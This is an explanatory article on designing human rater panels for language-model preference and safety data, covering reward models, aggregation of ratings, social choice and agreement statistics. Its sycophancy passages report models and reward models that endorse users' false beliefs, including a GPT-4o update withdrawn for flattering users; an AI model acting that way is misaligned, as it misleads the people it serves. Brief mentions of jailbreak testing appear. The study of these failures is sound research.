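# Statistical design of human rater panels for preference and safety data

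## How human ratings are used to train and test language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The companies that build these models pay people to judge the replies. A person might read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or read a conversation and mark it as safe or unsafe. Developers use these judgments to train a model towards the kind of answer people pick, and to test whether the finished model behaves acceptably. The people who judge a given set of material form a rater panel. Designing a panel means deciding who sits on it, how many members judge each item, and how to combine their judgments.

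Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, describes using human workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations as well as score fixed answers, so the number of exchanges is not the number of ratings.

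The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to work on control problems, where researchers wanted complex behaviour from a machine but could not easily write down a formula for it. Early work on language models had people choose among four candidate texts, but later projects settled on pairs.

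### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt and a rater's choice of the better one. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a collection of about 40,000 pairs, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail to follow a single pair from start to finish.

The rater reads a prompt, any earlier conversation, and two answers from different language models. The rater then picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (scored −3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), with no neutral option, or marks neither answer as valid. The rater also writes a sentence or two to justify the choice. Raters may search the web but may not ask another language model for help. Three to five people rate each pair independently.

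The procedure then reduces each pair's ratings to one number. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. The procedure keeps the three ratings that agree most (−2, −2 and −1), then averages and rounds them to −2, which means the first answer is better. The label doesn't reflect the two raters who preferred the second answer. The procedure discards a pair if its three closest ratings differ by more than two points, or if even one rater calls the pair invalid. Pairs that average out to a tie stay in the published data but are not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the remaining labels as ground truth. People make these judgments under particular instructions and time pressure, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

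The labels next go into a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the raters' choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

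$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another is modeled as the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded choice. It is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these values, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

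Because the formula gives each answer a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that human choices do form such circles when different qualities decide different comparisons. More important for panel design, the formula has no term for the rater; *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) says the standard objective "drops the annotator index". If 70% of the votes on a pair go to answer A, the best-fitting lead for that pair alone is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, whether everyone leans mildly towards A or seven in ten people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B.

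Discarding the record of who gave each rating loses usable information. Raj used PRISM, which keeps a stable identifier for each participant, and gave each of 1,394 raters their own baseline and scale for converting the reward model's scores into that person's ratings. This reduced prediction error on ratings held back for testing by 8.6% compared with using one conversion for everyone. The correction barely changed the model's ranking of answers, so the gain came from accounting for how people use a rating scale and provides little evidence about which answers they like.

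In the last step the reward model stands in for the panel. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, the training would push the model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols, training maximises

$$\text{average score} - \frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{distance from the starting model},$$

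where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Scores from one of NVIDIA's reward models, used this way on a model called Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, raised its result on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys alternatives to this approach. Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model, but it fits the same Bradley–Terry formula to the same pairs, so it depends on the panel just as much. Some developers replace human choices with those of another language model, and for mathematics and code they can often check answers automatically. Human judgment remains the reference for tone, helpfulness and safety, because no automatic check is conclusive for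 these qualities.

### From a safety rating to a test score

Safety raters usually judge one conversation at a time. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The rater sees each conversation, with its final turn highlighted, beside questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. The rater answers "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to each question. A single "Yes" is a reason to count the conversation as unsafe.

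The simplest way to turn raters' answers into a score is to take the majority answer for each conversation and report the share of conversations judged unsafe. With three raters per conversation, one changed vote can flip a label, which moves the result by half a percentage point in a test of 200 conversations.

In large tests, a program scores the responses and human raters check the program. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes one example, the first public safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its grades were based on flags from an automatic classifier called LlamaGuard, which marked 27,045 responses as unsafe. These were 4.8% of the total, which must therefore have exceeded half a million. That was too many for a panel to read, so people checked the classifier by labelling 1,320 responses, 660 of which it had flagged. A purely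 random sample of the same size would have contained only about 63 flagged responses, too few to show reliably how often a flag is wrong.

In such a system, a rater's mistake distorts the estimate of the classifier's accuracy, which affects how far anyone should trust all the grades, but it does not change the grade of the response being rated. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents version 1.0 of the benchmark, lists "an imperfect evaluator" among its main sources of uncertainty. Among other improvements for later versions, it suggests better instructions for the human raters and more raters per response.

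Testing also uses preference pairs. In arena-style comparisons, two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry formula can then rank the models from their wins and losses, scoring whole models instead of single answers.

### The table of items and raters

Preference and safety ratings both fit in a table with one row per item, one column per rater, and one rating in each filled cell. An item is one thing to be judged, such as a preference pair or a conversation. N is the number of items, and K is the number of ratings on each item. The design is the pattern of filled and empty cells, and it determines what anyone can learn from the data.

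The table below uses invented ratings to show four conversations and four raters under three designs. A 1 means "unsafe", a 0 means "safe", and a dash means the rater never saw the conversation. Each rater's answer to a given conversation would be the same under all three designs.

| Design | Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Share "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed (K = 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
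| | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Batches sharing raters (K = 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| | 3 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| | 4 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| One rating per item (K = 1) | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 of 1 |
| | 2 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| | 3 | – | 1 | – | – | 1 of 1 |
| | 4 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 of 1 |

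In the crossed design, every rater judges every item. Rater 1 calls every item unsafe and rater 4 calls none unsafe, which is easy to see in the table because both judged the same items. Item 2 also looks somewhat worse than item 4.

When the items in a batch share raters, the same people produce very different results. The raters in each batch agree perfectly, so items 1 and 2 look certainly unsafe and items 3 and 4 certainly safe. Most of that contrast comes from assigning the two strict raters to one batch and the two lenient raters to the other, but no one could detect this from the ratings alone. A planner can avoid the problem by having some raters work across batches, so that strict and lenient raters rate some of the same items.

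Collecting one rating per item is the cheapest way to cover many items, but it hides all disagreement between raters. Three of the four raters consider item 2 unsafe, yet it counts as safe because its one rating happened to come from rater 4. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product typically produce data of this form, since only the person who asked for an answer rates it.

Real datasets range widely between these patterns. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people each rate all 350 conversations in one of their two collections. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, the table was still full, with 36,400 ratings. In their other collection, 173 raters each rated some of the 990 conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, which fills a little over a third of the cells. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 raters, but at most five rated each pair, so fewer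 than one cell in a thousand holds a rating.

### What a designer has to decide, and what a mistake costs

Anyone filling in such a table has to decide how many raters should judge each item, what their disagreement means, and whose judgment should count for more.

Aroyo and colleagues report that each item is usually rated by three to five people. They collected far more ratings per item so that they could compare groups of raters. Each additional rating on an item uses money that could have paid for a rating on a new item.

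Disagreement is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's team discarded pairs with wide disagreement because they thought the task was too subjective or raters had missed something, which are quite different explanations. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) faced the same ambiguity in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on one public preference dataset, and for about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher. Reversing the labels on the most suspect pairs produced better reward models. They treated those labels as mistakes, and many probably were. In one example, the label favored "That's a tough one" over practical advice on studying for a test. But labels that recorded a consistent minority preference would have looked much the same, because the check favors agreement with most of the data.

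HelpSteer3-Preference settled part of the question of whose judgment counts by recruiting only raters with a relevant degree for science items and only raters with work experience for programming items. Liu and colleagues describe a statistical alternative, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number specific to each rater. When one answer scores one point higher than the other, a rater whose number is 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a rater whose number is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This puts the rater back into the model, but it only accounts for how consistently each rater follows a single shared ranking.

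Wrong choices by raters matter more when the labels are used for training than when they are only averaged and reported. Independent errors tend to cancel over many items, but a bias that many raters share does not, and optimisation can enlarge it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false belief. Under the training objective above, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. As an invented example, suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief half the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, the Bradley–Terry score is higher for agreeing answers by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and training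 multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. With the same ratings, the trained model agrees 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken user belief to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so this selection strengthens sound preferences as well as mistaken ones. Because the experiment measured reward models and not raters, it leaves open how much of the bias came from the raters and how much from fitting the models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends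 the argument to raters who work in distress. It argues that more data need not dilute a bias these raters share, though its numbers are illustrative.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The tests before release relied on similar judgments, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

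## What a panel's ratings are meant to estimate

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. Answer A is a friendly one-sentence yes. Answer B is a yes within certain daily limits, which it lists, but it is duller to read. Suppose also that if every adult in the country compared the two, 60% would choose A and 40% would choose B. How a designer should interpret this split depends on the target, which is the quantity the panel is meant to estimate.

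### Four targets for one split

A panel's ratings may be meant to estimate which answer is correct. Suppose the question is which of two replies gives accurate medical information, and 60% of the population picks A, but a pharmacist, who can settle the question, picks B. Recruiting more raters from that population makes the estimate worse, because a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong majority.

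The target may instead be the correct application of a written policy. If the developer requires any reply about medicines to state the maximum dose, and B does so but A does not, a rater should choose B even if they find the rule fussy. The split now suggests that most raters did not know the rule or that its wording confused them. Policy and fact can differ, since a policy may require a warning that doctors consider unnecessary.

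When the target is a population's view, a rater who reports a sincere preference cannot be mistaken. Errors come from asking too few people, or people who don't represent the population. In the painkiller pair, the majority prefers A, but the average preference could favor B if the 60% only slightly prefer A's friendlier tone and the 40% care a great deal about B's dose limits. Choosing between two answers does not record how strongly a rater prefers one.

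The last target is the label distribution, the share of the population that would give each label. Here it is 60% A and 40% B, and the disagreement does not need to be resolved. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, adopt this target for language models that act as judges. They define it as the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population prefers one answer to the other. They object that training on majority labels erases minority views.

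What counts as a good judge depends on whether the target is the majority answer or the distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of people pick A over B, and an automatic judge must state the probability that a random person picks A. Its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the person's choice (1 for A, 0 for B). A judge that always reports the majority answer, 1, has an average penalty of 0.40. A judge that reports 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24, the lowest possible. Li and colleagues trained judges with penalties of this kind and brought their predictions closer to the target distributions. The votes in their training data came from another language model playing varied personas, so the experiment tests the training method but provides little evidence about the spread of opinion in any human population.

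### Guidelines that prescribe a reading and guidelines that invite opinions

Raters can only give the kind of judgment that their instructions describe. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of writing those instructions. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply one stated belief instead of their own opinions, which suits a panel that checks replies against a policy. Under descriptive guidelines, raters report what they personally think, which suits a panel that measures a population's view or its label distribution.

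To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
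| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who received only a short definition agreed no better than people giving their own opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed on. A policy target therefore needs guidelines detailed enough to decide actual cases. The high kappa in the second group shows that raters converged, but not that the guidelines classified posts correctly, because a panel that faithfully applied a bad rule would have an equally high kappa.

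Prescriptive guidelines are useful when a developer needs one consistent behaviour, as a social media company does when it enforces its content rules. If raters disagree, either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. But prescriptive guidelines also have considerable drawbacks. Röttger and colleagues mention a leaked set of Facebook moderation guidelines that ran to 300 pages. Raters need training and time to consult such a document, and they still have to use their own judgment where it has gaps. Somebody also has to decide whose beliefs it encodes.

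Descriptive guidelines let a developer find out which items divide people and which groups see them differently. But a representative picture requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite gathered ratings of toxic language from 641 people and could cover only 15 texts. Descriptive data also makes quality control harder, because a low kappa no longer indicates careless work.

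Röttger and colleagues think neither approach is better in general. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because these datasets neither record a usable range of opinion nor encode one consistent belief.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what can happen when a developer pools answers to different questions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the combined data. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined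 model for 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with about 50% accuracy, so a developer needs both kinds of data. But the combined model's 25% rate resulted from pooling the data, and nobody had decided that it was the right compromise.

They also trained models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the separate halves, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that the labels mix several targets. Ranking replies by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

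### What a pooled Bradley–Terry fit estimates when people differ

Even when every rater answers the same question, pooling their ratings can produce a number that matches none of the four targets. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two answers and a 60–40 split, each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own lead for one answer over the other.

In the first case, 60% of people prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 3. Their chances of picking A are 73.1% and 4.7%, so the share of pooled choices that go to A is

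$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 0.46.$$

The fit ranks B above A, although a majority prefers A. A's mean lead over B is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the fit and the mean give the same ranking here.

Now let everyone feel three times as strongly, so that 60% prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 9:

$$0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.57.$$

A wins, although the mean lead has moved further towards B, to −1.8. This time the fit sides with the majority.

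The shape of the logistic curve explains the reversal. For small leads the curve is nearly straight, so each person's influence grows in proportion to how much they care, and the pooled result follows the mean. For large leads the curve is nearly flat, so someone who already picks B 99.99% of the time can barely add to B's total by caring more. Each person then counts for about one vote, and the pooled result follows the majority. Between these extremes, the fit can contradict both. If 50% prefer A by 0.1, 5% prefer A by 10 and 45% prefer B by 1, both the majority and the mean favour A, yet A receives only 43% of the choices. *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticises the standard fit for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a simple replacement.

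Collecting more choices of the same kind does not recover the mean. If the 40% in the second case preferred B by 30 instead of 9, the mean lead would fall from −1.8 to −10.2, but A's share would stay at 57%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove more generally in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two raters, two answers and unlimited comparisons, any algorithm's estimate of the mean scores can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some pair of raters.

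With more than two answers to a prompt, the pooled fit ranks them by their average win rate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for raters with differing preferences. The argument is short. Give each answer $y$ its own free score $r(y)$, and write $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who choose $y$ over $z$. At the best fit, no small change to any score improves the match with the data, which requires

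$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z).$$

The right side is the answer's actual win rate against the other answers in the pool. The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a higher score always goes with a higher average win rate. This rule can fail in real reward models because they compute all their scores from shared parameters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model of a simple linear form can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

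Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual cases, the average win rate gives the same ranking as the mean when people's deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This assumption is plausible when the deviations come from ordinary inattention, but it fails when one answer matters enormously to a few people. Their hypothetical example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so a pooled fit gives that information a low score, even though the few students who need it lose far more than the rest gain.

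Whether this is a defect depends on what the ratings are meant to estimate. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous too, since a small group with intense views could then steer the model. A developer who wants the mean needs raters to report how strong their preferences are, and has to assume that one person's "much better" means about the same as another's.

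### What single choices cannot reveal about raters

Anonymous forced choices do not let a developer identify the groups behind a split and then decide how to treat them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such data reveals only the average direction of preference on an item. In each of the three invented populations below, A receives 60% of the choices.

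| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives a different answer when asked again | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Averaging is reasonable for the first population. For the second, a developer might record the split or train different models for different users. The third consists mostly of non-attitudes, so a better question would help more than further votes. A designer can use the last two columns to tell these populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two disagreement rates measures lasting differences between people, and that offering an option to abstain measures how many have no preference. Collecting both kinds of data on a small part of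 the dataset would give estimates for that part.

The proof assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given that rater's settled views. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have more settled views than they do, so repeated questions need to be spaced apart. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data built to fit the theory.

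The problem remains when a dataset covers many items. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider an unlimited number of raters who each make one choice between two answers. Each rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance or style, and the weights vary from person to person. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, every pair of answers splits 50–50, just as it would if no rater had any preferences.

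Asking raters to pick a favourite among three answers can distinguish a divided population from one with no preference. Suppose half the raters score three answers 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Raters comparing any two of the answers still split evenly. But when they choose from all three, only 12% pick the second answer, compared with 33% if nobody had a preference.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that one choice per rater, among three or more options, is enough to recover the whole distribution of raters' weights. This requires that the answers vary along all the relevant features, that some sets contain nearly identical answers, and that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails. Raters' tastes must also be unrelated to the items they see. Many datasets violate this last condition because users write their own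 prompts, and so choose what they see.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and less can be learned from a finite dataset. In a simulation with two opposed types of rater and a third type, Chidambaram and colleagues fitted a separate model for each type. Having raters choose among three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposed types from 52% and 55% to 58% each, and slightly lowered it for the third type. Models trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77% for the opposed types, so three-way choices left most of the gap.

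Another remedy is to record who made each choice. To learn one person's weights from pairs alone, a developer needs at least as many varied choices from that person as there are weights, which is impractical for a large reward model. Learning how preferences vary across the population takes far fewer choices per person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two choices per person are enough to estimate how much the strength of preference varies between people, which allows an approximate correction to the pooled fit. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater identify the full mix of types. An anonymous identifier takes almost no storage, and without one a developer cannot apply these corrections later.

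### Combining ratings as a problem of social choice

Even a developer who knew exactly who prefers what would still have to decide how to combine the preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. They say that developers who ignore the theory still use a voting rule, but a poorly understood one. Ranking by average win rate, for example, is an old voting rule called the Borda count.

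Adding answer C, a clumsier copy of B, to the painkiller pair shows how much the rule can matter. The 60% who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins only 40% of the time against A but always beats C, so its average is 70%, and the pooled fit puts it first. If the developer had replaced the votes on each pair with a majority label before fitting, perhaps to remove noise, A would have come first because it wins both of its contests. Halpern and colleagues point out that this common step replaces the Borda count with a different voting rule, the Copeland rule.

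In voting theory, B and C are clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. Clones are rare in elections but common here, because language models produce many versions of the same reply. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores from the standard fit. They protect the scores by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. This method requires the developer to choose a measure of how similar two texts are.

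Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The method must produce a consistent ranking from any set of votes, respect unanimous preferences, rank A against B using only people's preferences between A and B, and give no single person control of the outcome. The Borda count fails the third condition, as the example of the clumsy copy shows.

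In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and the winner depends on the voting rule. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, removes C and elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which resolves circular majorities by dropping the narrowest one, elects B.

The rule for combining ratings also affects whether raters have a reason to answer honestly. Suppose one rater thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first rater pulls the average from 5 down to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median stays at 6 whatever the first rater reports. Paid raters may have little interest in manipulating a model, but an organised group of users with a feedback button might want to.

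The comparison with voting is weakest when a question has a right answer. If most raters are wrong about a drug dose, the model's answer should not reflect their view. Conitzer and colleagues respond that input from varied people also tends to improve accuracy on factual questions, but this is true only if those people don't all make the same mistakes. They also leave open whether raters should have equal votes, since some have more experience than others.

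A different objection is that developers should write down one standard and have raters apply it, rather than have raters vote. Röttger and colleagues give the main reasons for this approach, without claiming that it suits every purpose. A company often needs a single behaviour that it can specify in advance. People outside the company can also read a written guideline and object to it. In Constitutional AI, which takes this idea further, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them to generate the preference labels.

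Halpern and colleagues answer that a written standard moves the disagreement to the principles themselves. Somebody has to combine people's views on which principles to include and decide what happens when two principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues add that Constitutional AI's creators described their first list of principles as fairly ad hoc.

This reply is correct, but a written rule still has an advantage because critics can point to a sentence about dose limits and dispute it, whereas they can't point to the place in a reward model where the 40% were outvoted. A written rule therefore looks better than a vote for the painkiller pair. Rules about whether a joke goes too far or a reply sounds cold are much harder to write. Raters will fill the gaps in those rules with their own taste, and the developer will still need some way to combine their tastes.

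Conitzer and colleagues outline an approach between the two. Raters would rank several answers and justify the ranking by saying how well each answer meets the principles on a fixed list. A model would learn to score answers on each principle separately, and would learn from the raters' overall rankings how to combine the scores.

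## Measuring agreement between raters and the reliability of a panel

Whichever target a developer chooses, the labels are of little use if different raters would have produced very different ones. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which ratings reflect differences between items rather than differences between raters or chance. Several coefficients measure it, and their values can differ considerably on the same data.

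### Five coefficients from one table

In the invented ratings below, three raters each mark six conversations as unsafe (1) or safe (0).

| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs that match, here 14 of 18, or 77.8%. It is easy to understand, but raters who flipped coins would agree half the time.

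Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own rates of "unsafe" but assigned the labels at random. Raters 1 and 2 agree on five of the six conversations, so $p_o = 0.833$. Rater 1 calls four unsafe and rater 2 calls three, so $p_e = \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{3}{6} + \frac{2}{6} \times \frac{3}{6} = 0.50$ and kappa is (0.833 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.67. Raters 1 and 3 agree on four, and their kappa is 0.40. A negative kappa would mean less agreement than expected by chance.

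Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. It uses the same formula, but $p_o$ is the percent agreement over all pairs of raters, and $p_e$ comes from the pooled labels. Nine of the 18 labels are "unsafe", so $p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$, and kappa is (0.778 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.56.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

In a full table, $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the table. Four of the 18 same-item pairs disagree, so $D_o$ is 0.222. Each rating differs from nine of the other 17, so $D_e$ is 0.529 and alpha is 0.58. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, and the user can choose how much weight to give each disagreement. With scores from 1 to 10, for example, squaring the differences gives much less weight to a disagreement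 between 2 and 3 than to one between 2 and 9.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of rating variance due to items:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The error term covers everything that makes ratings of one item differ, including differences in how strict the raters are. Researchers mostly use the ICC for numerical scores, but it also works if the 0s and 1s in the table are treated as numbers. The three ratings have a variance of 0.333 on conversations 3 and 4 and zero on the rest, which averages to an error variance of 0.111. The six conversation averages have a variance of 0.211. Rating error contributes a third of the error variance, or 0.037, to this figure because each average uses three ratings. Subtracting it leaves 0.174 for the variance between conversations, and the ICC is 0.174/(0.174 + 0.111) = 0.61.

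The last three values (0.56, 0.58 and 0.61) differ only because the coefficients adjust differently for the small number of items. With several hundred conversations, they would be almost the same. Coefficients that rest on different assumptions can differ much more. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite research in which scores ranged from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient.

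### Low kappa when almost every item is safe

Most conversations in a typical safety test are safe, which can make kappa low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters judge the same 1,000 conversations and each flags 30 as unsafe, but only 15 are flagged by both. They disagree on 30, so they agree on 97%. Two raters who each flagged 30 conversations at random would agree on $0.03^2 + 0.97^2$, or 94.2%, on average, so kappa is only 0.48. If both had flagged half of the conversations, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

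Elangovan and colleagues question whether this penalty is fair. Chance agreement matters if raters guess when unsure, but a conscientious rater who reads a conversation and marks it safe is not guessing. They also show that disagreement on a few rare labels can sharply reduce alpha while percent agreement barely changes.

Their objection is reasonable for tasks where every label matters equally. But a safety panel's main job is to find the rare unsafe items, and in the example, each rater flagged only half of the conversations the other flagged. If the two raters had flagged entirely different conversations, they would still have agreed on 94% of the total, and kappa would have been slightly below zero. A developer can show the problem by reporting the share of one rater's flags that a second rater confirms, alongside percent agreement and kappa.

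*CompOrca* (2026) contains a real example, although its "raters" were five passes of one language model. The model marked the answers in a training corpus as compliant or noncompliant, and each pass flagged about 3% as noncompliant. Any two passes agreed on 97.9% to 98.6% of the answers, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.677. All five passes flagged fewer than half of the answers that any one pass flagged.

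### From one rater to a panel's average

The coefficients above describe how closely individual raters agree. Developers often use the average of several ratings instead, which is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging K ratings divides the error variance by K and leaves the item variance unchanged. Putting this into the definition of the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula, named after two psychologists who each published it in 1910:

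$$\text{reliability of } K \text{ raters} = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K - 1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the single-rater value. For the table of six conversations, $\rho$ is 0.61, and the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.82.
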